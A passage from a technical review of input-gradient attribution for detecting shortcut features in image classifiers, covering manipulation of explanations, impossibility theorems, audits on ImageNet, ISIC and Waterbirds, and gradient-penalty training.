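More thorough testing of the model does not show whether a masked feature is a suppressor or a shortcut. Wilming and colleagues show that measuring importance by shuffling or removing a feature also gives importance to the suppressor, because accuracy falls. Noise tests such as RCS have the same problem. The missing information is in the data, so a method called Pattern computes the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example, this covariance is zero for x₂, but it would normally be nonzero for a shortcut. Haufe and colleagues report that two recent methods, PatternGAM and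 PatternLocal, extend this approach to nonlinear models.

Checking one pixel at a time can miss features that depend on several pixels together. In the toy images by Ross and colleagues, the corner rule compares four pixels with one another, so no single corner pixel needs to be associated with the class. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various attribution methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations, but describes the effect of suppressors in practice as hard to estimate.

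### Shifts shared by every class score

A classifier with several classes usually converts its class scores zₖ into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added quantity can be any function g(x) of the image. The gradient of each score then changes by ∇g(x), which can be any vector at a given image, while every prediction stays the same.

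The skin-lesion model can be written with two class scores whose difference is 6s − 2x. The table below shows three versions of it.

| Function added to both scores | Benign score | Malignant score | Masked-to-core ratio, benign score | Masked-to-core ratio, probability of benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6s − 2x | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −6s | −2x | −6s | 0 | 3 |
| 2x | 6s | 2x | Infinite | 3 |

For every image, all three models give the same diagnosis with the same confidence. But the gradient of the benign score makes the second model appear to ignore the patch and the third appear to ignore the lesion.

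This problem does not affect any output that can be computed from the probabilities alone. Such outputs include the probabilities themselves, their logarithms, the usual classification loss, and the summed log-probabilities that Ross and colleagues penalise. The difference between two class scores is also unaffected because the shift cancels, but a single score is affected. If no class score has any slope in the masked region, the probabilities have none there either. But a large slope in every score may only reflect a shared shift, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

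*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a standard image network. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heatmaps computed from the scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities didn't change. The heatmaps come from the network's last convolutional layer rather than the pixels, but the same algebra applies.

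Someone has to make such an alteration deliberately, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks contain large shared shifts. To explain why the score gradients of ordinary networks look sensible, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a class score partly measures how typical the image is of that class. Its gradient would then reflect what images look like as well as how the network tells classes apart. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and strengthened or weakened the match between the scores and the distribution of images. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. Gradients from the network with the stronger match identified unimportant pixels better than those from an ordinary network, and those from the network with the weaker match did worse. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients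 to interpret a classifier.

### Curvature and manipulation

Using the gradient of the loss instead of the scores removes the shared shift, but the gradient can still change a lot while the output hardly changes. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid wave, ε sin(kx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε but the slope by up to εk. With ε = 0.001 and k = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope changes by up to 10.

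Such a wave has high *curvature*, meaning its slope changes quickly from place to place. With two inputs, curvature can also shift the gradient from the core region to the masked region. Let f = √(x² + s²), the distance from the origin, where x is the core input and s is the masked input. At x = 0.01, s = 0, the gradient is (1, 0), so the masked sensitivity is zero. At x = 0, s = 0.01, the gradient is (0, 1), so the core sensitivity is zero. The output is 0.01 at both points and everywhere on the quarter circle between them, which is only 0.016 long.

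Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a general version of this. They consider the surface of all inputs that give a network the same output, along which the gradient always points at right angles to the surface. If h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby points p and q on the surface,

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q)

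where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood and d is the distance between the points measured along the surface. In the circle example, the curvature is 1/0.01 = 100, so the bound is 100 × 0.0157 = 1.57, and the actual change is 1.41. The theorem applies to networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is unlimited.

They also exploited this curvature in practice. For each attribution method, they took 100 ImageNet photographs and adjusted each one over a few thousand optimisation steps, aiming to make its attribution map match that of an unrelated photograph without changing the network's output. The changes to the photographs were barely visible, and the resulting maps closely matched their targets. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack worked on plain gradients,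 integrated gradients and four other methods.

The proposed remedy is to compute the gradient on a smoothed copy of the network, with softplus in place of ReLU. This largely recovered the original maps and made new attacks harder. Averaging the gradient over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) had a similar effect but took more computation. Both methods measure the network's average behaviour around an image instead of its exact gradient at that image.

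In a routine check for shortcuts, training is a more serious concern than an attack on the photographs, which is unlikely. A gradient penalty trains the network to change the gradients that researchers want to measure. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's outputs on the data place few limits on its gradients. If the data lie on a surface within the space of all possible inputs, a function can keep the same values on that surface while its slopes at right angles to the surface take any values.

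A shortcut that always agrees with the core feature creates exactly this freedom. Suppose that the masked input s equals the core input x in every training image, and let d = s − x. The function

f = x + d³ / (d² + 0.0001)

equals x on all the training data, where its core slope is 1 and its masked slope is 0. Both the masked sensitivity and the ratio are therefore perfect. But once s and x differ by much more than 0.01, the fraction is close to d, and f is close to x + (s − x) = s. With x = 1 and s = −1, the output is −0.99995. The model follows the shortcut whenever the two features clearly disagree, and its gradients on the training images give no sign of it.

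### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some theorems state more broadly that whole families of attribution methods can't be used to answer questions about a model's behaviour. The best known are in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), whose main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output over chosen baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients, two popular methods, have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others, and integrated gradients averages slopes along a line from a baseline to the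 image.

For a model with one input and a baseline of 0, every complete method must give the input x = 1 the score f(1) − f(0). The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − 3x² both get a score of 1, but their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −2. The score therefore doesn't show whether raising x would raise or lower the output.

The theorem is about deciding between two descriptions of how the output behaves as a feature varies within a set range around one input. For example, the paper formalises the search for spurious features as a choice between "flat" and "changing". The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range. Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. This is a worst-case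 result over all models in the class, so a method could still work well on the models that training usually produces.

Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues instead prove that, for a small enough range, the gradient perfectly separates models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are not. Their wording suggests that one range works for a whole class of models, but this is true only if the class limits how fast slopes can change. For any range r and threshold ε, the function 2εx²/r has zero slope at x = 0 but changes by 2εr within the range, twice what their definition of a sensitive model requires. For a single given model, the result holds and amounts to the definition of a slope.

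Their experiments used a larger range, moving one feature by up to 10% of its spread in the data. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the attributions identified the features that affected the output most. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on all three image datasets every method was close to guessing. This is evidence against reading single pixels, but weaker evidence against reading masked regions, because the experiments never changed or scored a group of pixels together.

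*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some support for scoring groups of features. It proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. A mask also groups pixels, but the positive result does not cover the norm of a region's gradient.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a different limit, with a proof checked by computer in the proof language Lean. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can differ in which one they rely on more. A single ranking used for all the models must therefore be wrong about some of them or leave the two features unranked. This limit applies to gradients too, but it matters little when testing one particular network, because the aim is to find out which of the possible models training has produced. It matters more for claims about a training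 method, which need measurements from several training runs.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) prove another theorem, which does apply directly to plain gradients. It shows that a simple network's gradient for one image can highlight places where the relevant feature appears only in other images.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and recording the output. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steep the model can be, but the number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether 5% changes to ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The corner patch in Decoy-MNIST is larger, at 16 pixels. Testing one specific change, such as deleting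 the patch, takes only one extra run per image but leaves all other changes untested.

### What a small gradient along a path guarantees

Despite these failures, small gradients can prove that a model barely responds to a masked feature, provided that they stay small over the whole change in question. Let x and x′ be two images that differ only in masked pixels, and let G be the largest masked sensitivity at any point on the straight line between them. The mean value theorem says that a smooth function's total change along a line equals its slope at some point on the line times the length of the line. It follows that

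|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ G × ‖x′ − x‖

Proposition 1 of Sundararajan and colleagues gives an exact counterpart. When each pixel's average slope along the line from x to x′ is multiplied by the change in that pixel, the products sum to f(x′) − f(x). This also holds for ReLU networks, whose slopes jump at kinks.

The bound can be very loose. For tanh(10s), the steepest slope between s = 1 and s = −1 is 10 and the line has length 2, so the bound is 20, ten times the actual change. The bound also weakens as the masked region grows. Changing 10,000 pixel values by 0.5 each is a step of length 50. If masked sensitivity never exceeded 0.01 along that step, the bound would still allow the output to change by 0.5, enough to reverse a diagnosis if the output is a probability.

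Establishing G at all is the harder problem, because measurements at the ends of the line, or at a sample of points between them, can miss a steep section. With tanh(1000s), 95% of the change happens in the middle 0.2% of the line. Ten evenly spaced measurements from s = 1 to s = −1 would all give a slope of practically zero. Ghitu and colleagues note that finding the largest masked gradient within a region is NP-complete even for fully connected networks, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The alternatives are to search for steep points, which may miss the steepest, or to compute a certified upper limit, which may be much too high.

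If a limit δ on masked sensitivity holds throughout a region, then by the mean value theorem a masked change of length ε within that region moves the output by at most δε. Ghitu and colleagues derive a weaker bound, δε(1 + ε/2), using the gradient's rate of change. The extra term is unnecessary because a limit on the gradient at every point already accounts for curvature.

Training data rarely cover the whole line between two images. The line from a lesion photographed with a patch to the same lesion without one passes through images with a half-faded patch, which ISIC doesn't contain. The gradient also goes unchecked at the end without a patch, because that image's empty mask leaves out the pixels where a patch could appear.

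## Tests on models that are already trained

The functions in the previous section were chosen because they are misleading. Ordinary training might rarely produce similar functions, and only experiments on trained networks can show how often it does.

### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

A simple experiment is to blank out the pixels with the largest gradients and see how far a network's accuracy falls. But a photograph full of blank pixels looks like nothing in the training data, so accuracy might fall for that reason alone. Shah and colleagues get around this by training new networks on the altered images. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

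1. Train a network on the original images.
2. In each image, rank the pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score.
3. Make two new datasets. One keeps the top k% of pixels in every image and sets the rest to zero. The other does the same with the bottom k%.
4. Train a new network of the same design on each dataset, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.

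DiffROAR = (accuracy with the top k%) − (accuracy with the bottom k%)

A random ranking would score about zero. A positive score means pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label than pixels with small ones, and a negative score means they carry less.

Shah and colleagues compared plain training with adversarial training, which makes the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error. They tried values of k from 5% to 100%.

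| Dataset | Network | After plain training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, and larger |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | Close to a random ranking for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

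On both sets of photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the label better than those with the largest, unless the network had been adversarially trained. For three other convolutional architectures, keeping 20% of the pixels gave scores of roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after plain training and about 15 after adversarial training. Gradients of the loss produced the same pattern as gradients of the class score, so a shift shared by every class score cannot explain the pattern.

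Like the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, these results are stronger evidence against interpreting single pixels than against comparing regions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly identical, so scattered pixels with small gradients may still show the object's outline. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original one.

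DiffROAR also does not distinguish core features from shortcuts. The coloured patches in the ISIC skin-lesion images are highly informative about the label, so a network whose gradients were largest on the patches could score very well.

### Feature leakage

With real photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset where the answer is known. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

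The input gradients were large in both blocks after plain training, but only on the digit after adversarial training. If an annotator had masked the pattern block, the masked-to-core ratio would have made the plainly trained networks appear to rely heavily on a block they did not need.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. Networks with standard training then had large gradients only on the digit, as expected if leakage were the cause. They also ruled out the random starting weights as the cause, since the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated. Five other attribution methods showed the same leakage, including one that covers small squares of the image and records the change in output.

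The leaked gradient is accurate, because drawing faint strokes of a digit into the pattern block would change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that gradients reflect such hypothetical changes. But the gradient does not show that the pattern already in the block matters to the prediction. Most photographs raise the same problem, because the object can appear almost anywhere in the frame. A network that recognises a dog in any position may well have large gradients in the background of every dog photograph, so high masked sensitivity is weak evidence of a shortcut when the core object's position varies between images.

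The version with the digit always on top illustrates the opposite mistake. The networks' gradients were nearly ideal, yet accuracy fell to about 55%, barely above guessing, when the digit moved to the bottom. The networks relied on the right feature, but only where it had appeared in training.

### The theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can arise in a simplified version of the dataset. Each input has d blocks, and its label y is 1 or −1. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal yu plus a little noise, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. The remaining blocks contain only noise.

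The network has one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges on such a network, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, one whose weakest correct answer is as strong as possible. The theorem says that if the noise is below 1/(10d), there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the following size in block j, for every input:

- c, if j is one of the first d/2 blocks
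- 0, if j is one of the others

Here c is a positive constant. The gradient separates the blocks where the signal can appear from those where it never does, but it doesn't show where the signal is in a particular input. The theorem establishes only that one such classifier exists, so other maximum-margin classifiers might behave differently.

In the smallest case, there are ten single-number inputs and no noise. One of the first five inputs equals y and the other nine are zero. The function

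f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

always equals y, and its slope is 1 for each of the first five inputs. If the input containing the signal is core and the other nine are masked, core sensitivity is 1 and masked sensitivity is √4 = 2. The masked-to-core ratio is therefore 2, although every masked input is empty. When Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on these data, it too gave equal weight to the first five inputs.

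Adversarial training changed this. Shah and colleagues let each input move by up to 0.35, which breaks the simple sum: when y = 1, five such changes can lower f from 1 to −0.75. One rule that survives is to disregard any value smaller than 0.5:

g = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)], summed over the first five inputs

After the changes, the signal's magnitude is still at least 0.65 and the empty inputs' magnitudes are at most 0.35, so g has the right sign. The slope of g is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. The adversarially trained network had the same gradient pattern, whatever rule it had learned.

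Large changes to the masked inputs confuse g as easily as f, even though the drop in the ratio from 2 for f to 0 for g suggests a complete fix. If a second, contradictory signal of −y appears in one of the empty inputs, both functions give exactly 0. They differ only in their response to small changes in those inputs.

### Planted shortcuts

BlockMNIST contains no shortcut. A more direct way to test an attribution method is to plant a shortcut, confirm that the network has learned it, and see whether the attributions change accordingly.

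In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a solid block of colour to training images at a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. They trained separate classifiers with the block in 0% of the images, 10%, and so on up to 100%. As the share rose, accuracy on clean images fell further behind accuracy on images with the blocks. They then measured how much each classifier depended on ordinary concepts, such as eyeglasses or blond hair in photographs of faces. An attribution method that tracks reliance should give these concepts less importance as the classifiers rely more on the coloured block.

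The experiment did not include plain input gradients. The closest method was TCAV, which measures how steeply the output changes as a network's internal activations move in a direction that represents a concept. Its average scores did not correlate significantly with the classifiers' growing reliance on the block (0.27 for faces and −0.42 for everyday scenes). The method that Tokas and colleagues propose, also called Hide and Seek, finds images that contain a concept, hides the part of the image where the concept appears, and records how much the predicted probability changes. Its correlations were 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes.

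This is some evidence for changing a feature outright instead of measuring a slope, but it is weaker evidence against masked sensitivity. TCAV estimates each concept's direction from example images, which is a source of error that input gradients don't have. Each correlation also rests on only 11 classifiers. The experiment tested whether ordinary concepts faded, not whether any method identified the coloured block. Masked sensitivity has an easier task because someone has already marked the suspect region.

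Tokas and colleagues ran the planted test partly because their main comparison could favour their own method, Hide and Seek. In that comparison, they scored each method by how closely it agreed with the effect of blacking out concepts whose outlines they already had. Hide and Seek also hides parts of images, so some agreement is expected. On faces, its rank correlations with that effect were 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV.

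### Adding noise to real photographs

In 2022, two large audits compared pretrained image classifiers by adding noise to one region at a time. Moayeri and colleagues compiled RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes such as ships, birds and trucks. They froze each pretrained network and trained a new last layer for the ten classes, which gave every network at least 90% accuracy on clean images. They calculated relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), which is higher when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

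Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of all the groups, followed by SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph. The audit also covered transformers, which divide an image into patches and let distant patches influence each other. Convolutional networks such as ResNets instead build up from small neighbourhoods. As the noise grew stronger, RFS rose in transformers but stayed roughly constant in ResNets.

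The results depended on the class as well as the network. Many ship photographs were more vulnerable to noise in the background than to noise on the ship. In some of the worst cases, heatmaps highlighted water and coastlines for ships, and twigs and branches for birds.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* reports a larger audit of 42 models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It uses relative core sensitivity (RCS), the equivalent score for core masks. Convolutional models averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. The table lists some of the individual results. The adversarial budget is the largest Euclidean distance by which training could move an image.

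| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy (noise outside the core) | Spurious accuracy (noise on the core) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| ResNet50, adversarial budget 1 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 |
| ResNet50, adversarial budget 3 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 67.7% | 0.28 |
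| DeiT-B (transformer) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |

CLIP learns from images paired with text and can classify photographs into classes it was not trained on. Its two transformers had the lowest scores in the audit.

Architecture probably doesn't fully explain the gap between 0.41 and 0.23. Transformers and ResNets scored similarly when both were trained without labels, using DINO and MoCo-v3. Many of the low-scoring transformers had also been trained on heavily altered images, and the researchers wonder whether those alterations damaged the core regions and so taught the models to rely on other parts of the image.

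EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 have almost the same clean accuracy, but EfficientNet-B4's core accuracy is 9 points higher. The paper uses this pair to argue, correctly, that ordinary accuracy doesn't fully describe a model's quality. But the pair is poor evidence that the models differ in how much they rely on core features. Their RCS values differ by only 0.05, and EfficientNet-B4 is also nearly 15 points ahead when the noise is on the core, so its lead mostly comes from tolerating noise better.

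The audit's training and test sets together contain 1,281,167 images, exactly as many as ImageNet's training set. Most of the 42 models had therefore already trained on the photographs used to test them. They might recognise these photographs from almost any part of the image, which could make them look less dependent on the core than they would be with new images.

### Is noise a fair test?

The objection to blanking out pixels also applies to adding noise, since neither audit retrained the networks on noisy images. When Shah and colleagues ran DiffROAR without retraining, the results were inconsistent across network types.

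The denominators of RFS and RCS correct for how well a model tolerates noise overall, but not for noise that is more confusing on some kinds of content than on others. For example, noise gives a smooth sky a texture, which a network might mistake for something else even if it didn't rely on the sky in the original photograph.

RCS is also less stable for models that stay highly accurate under noise. DeiT-B misclassifies 5.4% of images with noise outside the core and 8.4% with noise on it, and its RCS comes entirely from that 3-point difference. For ResNet50, the difference is 27 points. Scores calculated from such different gaps may not be comparable, which is a reason for caution about the comparison between transformers and convolutional models.

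Other tests partly support the audits. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR were again affected most. Grey backgrounds are also unlike the training data, but in a different way from noise.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* also analysed unaltered photographs. For each class, it compared the images that an adversarially trained ResNet50 had wrongly assigned to the class with those correctly assigned. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious features more strongly and the core features less strongly. For instance, a cloudy sky seems to have made the network label a fireboat as an airship. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped. For example, the network correctly identified a matchstick from its flame in a photograph that showed little else of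 it.

This analysis avoids the objection about unfamiliar images. However, it covers only one network, and it shows an association between activations and mistakes without an intervention to test whether one causes the other.

### Why adversarial training improves gradients but lowers RCS

Adversarial training made input gradients much better at picking out informative pixels, but in both audits it made networks more sensitive to noise in the background relative to noise in the object. Average RCS fell from 0.44 for ordinary ResNets to 0.38 for adversarially trained ones. In the Salient ImageNet audit, this fall came entirely from the models with a budget of 3, while the two with a budget of 1 scored slightly higher than their ordinary counterparts. In RIVAL10, the budget made little difference.

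The findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. DiffROAR and BlockMNIST test whether gradients highlight the pixels that carry information about the label. The water around a ship carries a good deal of this information, unlike the pattern block in BlockMNIST, which carries none. A network that relies on the water, and whose gradients highlight the water, would do well on DiffROAR and badly on RFS, because its gradients would accurately show that it relies on the wrong feature.

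The size of the change also matters. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to half of a 224-by-224 colour photograph moves the image a distance of about 69, while the adversarial training covered distances of up to 3. Random noise does much less damage than a worst-case change of the same size, but there is still no reason to expect a model that behaves well within a distance of 3 to do so at 69.

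Moayeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch with GradCAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heatmap. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, but their heatmaps matched the outlines of the objects well, so the heatmaps alone would have given little reason to suspect a problem.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests have tended to use known shortcuts or hide whole objects. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained three convolutional networks and two transformers on ISIC and Waterbirds. The original ISIC collection has no malignant images with coloured patches, so they inserted patches into some of the malignant test images. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In its training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of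 landbirds on land, while half the test images of each type have the other background.

On ISIC, worst-group accuracy was 12% and 16% for the transformers and between 22% and 42% for the convolutional networks. On Waterbirds, it was 65% and 66% for the transformers, within the convolutional networks' range of 46% to 70%. The transformers were therefore more vulnerable to the shortcut in ISIC but not to the one in Waterbirds, so a general rule about architecture looks doubtful.

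Tokas and colleagues applied Hide and Seek to ten image-captioning models, ranging from systems published in 2017 to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They hid objects in photographs of people and recorded how the probabilities of caption words such as "he" and "she" changed. For each model, they listed the 20 objects, out of 79, that most favoured male words and the 20 that most favoured female words. Ties were on the male list for nine of the ten models, and cakes were on the female list for seven. By chance, an object would be on a given list for about a quarter of the models.

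This kind of test needs only a model's outputs, whereas computing masked sensitivity requires its weights. People outside the company therefore can't compute it for a closed model such as GPT-4o.

### Core features that a network has but doesn't use

A network that follows a shortcut may still compute the core feature internally. Researchers can check by freezing every layer except the last, which combines the internal features into class scores, and retraining that layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy recovers, the frozen layers must already have contained information about the core feature.

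Le and colleagues did this with deep feature reweighting. They also used GradCAM to draw a heatmap for each unit that feeds the last layer, and measured what share of the highlighted area fell on the shortcut. The last two columns of the table give the average share.

| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Share on the shortcut before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ISIC | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
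| ResNet18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer), ISIC | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer), Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 20 to 60 points while the heatmap score hardly changed. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining the last layer changes how the network combines its features without removing what it has learned about the shortcut.

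They also tested PruSC, which removes connections throughout the network. On ISIC, it raised ResNet18's worst-group accuracy to 73%, about the same as last-layer retraining, but lowered the heatmap score to 0.18. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well when a shortcut fails and have very different heatmaps.

Deleting the units that focused most on the patch was much less effective, raising worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Many units responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. When Le and colleagues removed a larger set of connections that seemed to encode the patch, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so those connections also carried useful information about the lesion.

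They also trained ResNet18 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. On test images where the two didn't match, the network recognised 34% of landbirds and 22% of waterbirds. That is worse than guessing between two classes, but a network that looked only at the background would score close to zero, so the birds themselves had some influence.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, examined where in a network the damage occurs. They trained networks in parallel, some on clean data and some on data in which a shortcut almost always matched the label, and built hybrids whose earlier layers came from one kind of training and whose later layers came from the other. Measuring every error rate on clean test images, they define two quantities:

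core-feature forgetting = error(early layers from shortcut data, later layers from clean data) − error(all layers from clean data)

shortcut encoding = error(all layers from shortcut data) − error(early layers from clean data, later layers from shortcut data)

Forgetting is the damage that remains even when the later layers are trained on clean data, while encoding is the damage that disappears if the early layers were never trained on data containing the shortcut.

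On Waterbirds, ResNet18 had an error rate of 2.1% when trained on clean data and 18.2% when trained on shortcut data. When only the last layer was trained on clean data and the earlier layers on shortcut data, the error was about 7.5%. The last layer therefore accounted for two-thirds of the 16.1-point increase, and the earlier layers' features were still good enough for fairly accurate classification. When only the last layer was trained on shortcut data and the earlier layers on clean data, the error was about 2.2%, almost as low as with clean data alone. The shortcut data did little harm to the last layer unless the earlier layers had already learned to encode the shortcut.

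Tsoy and Konstantinov repeated this with four architectures and three datasets. In every combination, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting, while most of the encoding took place in earlier layers. Which layers these were depended on the dataset. A small digit blended into the corner of each image tended to affect earlier layers than a correlation between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces.

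These networks, like those of Le and colleagues, were pretrained on ImageNet, so they already had useful features for recognising objects before they were trained on data containing the shortcut. Le and colleagues warn that retraining the last layer would fail for a network that had never learned the core features properly, and that high overall accuracy could hide the problem.

An input gradient doesn't reveal which of these situations a network is in. Suppose one internal unit computes the core feature x, another computes the shortcut s, and the last layer calculates f = x + 3s. The masked-to-core ratio is 3. Retraining the last layer could change the output to f = x, which would lower the ratio to 0 even though both units still compute the same features. A network with no unit for s would also have a ratio of 0. The ratio depends on the weights that connect the features to the output,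 so it measures how much the output relies on the features, not whether the network represents them. It also doesn't show whether the network will work in new conditions, since f = x fails when the core feature itself looks different, as it did when the digit in BlockMNIST moved to the other block.

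## Training with a gradient penalty at each example

Researchers can use the input gradient in training as well as in testing. In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a penalty on masked sensitivity, known as "right for the right reasons". Most later methods either modify this penalty or are compared with it.

### The loss, term by term

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For images xₙ with masks mₙ, and with pₖ for the probability of class k, the loss is

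L = Σₙ [−log p(correct class of xₙ)] + λ₁ Σₙ ‖mₙ ⊙ ∇ Σₖ log pₖ(xₙ)‖² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual prediction error, which is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The second is the gradient penalty, the sum of the squared masked slopes of the summed log-probabilities. The third is weight decay, a common addition that keeps the weights small and doesn't depend on the masks. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. Ross and colleagues used 0.0001 for λ₂ and usually 1,000 for λ₁.

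An unannotated image has a mask of zeros and adds nothing to the penalty, so annotators can label only part of a dataset. A mask of ones discourages sensitivity to every part of the image. Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that this is nearly the same as double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced in 1992 to help networks generalise.

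The loss shrinks masked slopes but does not enlarge core ones. Ross and colleagues explain that core slopes ought to be small when an image is far from the decision boundary, and that nobody knows in advance how large they should be elsewhere. In the skin-lesion model used earlier, the slope of the probability with respect to border irregularity has magnitude 0.5 for one image and 0.016 for another, so no single target would suit both, even though the model applies the same rule to them.

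Ross and colleagues prefer a gradient penalty to deleting the masked pixels because human masks can be imprecise, and a penalty still lets the network use a masked pixel if it helps enough. With a penalty, they also don't have to decide what to put in place of deleted pixels.

### The gradient of a gradient

Training to reduce the penalty requires computing how the masked input gradients change with each weight, which means taking a gradient of a gradient.

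Let a be the weight on the patch colour s in the skin-lesion model, so that z = as − 2x, with a currently 6. For the image with a vivid patch (x = 0.6, s = 1), the masked slope of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2p)a = −5.90, and its square is 34.8. Increasing a to 6.01 raises the square to about 35.0, a slope of roughly 12.8 per unit of a, so minimising the penalty lowers a. If the lesion is benign, minimising the prediction error raises a, but with a slope of only 0.008, because the model already predicts benign with high confidence.

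For the image with a faint patch, where p = 0.5, the penalty and its slope are both zero, so only the prediction error affects a.

In a deep network, the program first runs the image forward and then carries the slopes back to the pixels. It then runs backpropagation through both passes, as one calculation, to find the slope of the penalty with respect to every weight. An ordinary training step needs only one forward and one backward pass, so the penalty adds considerably to training time and memory use. Rao and colleagues found that training ran up to 2.1 times as fast when they penalised attributions at a network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, and the pixel-level attributions often improved almost as much.

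### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Researchers usually set a number like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-back images. That fails here because held-back images normally contain the same shortcut, so a network that relies on it will score well.

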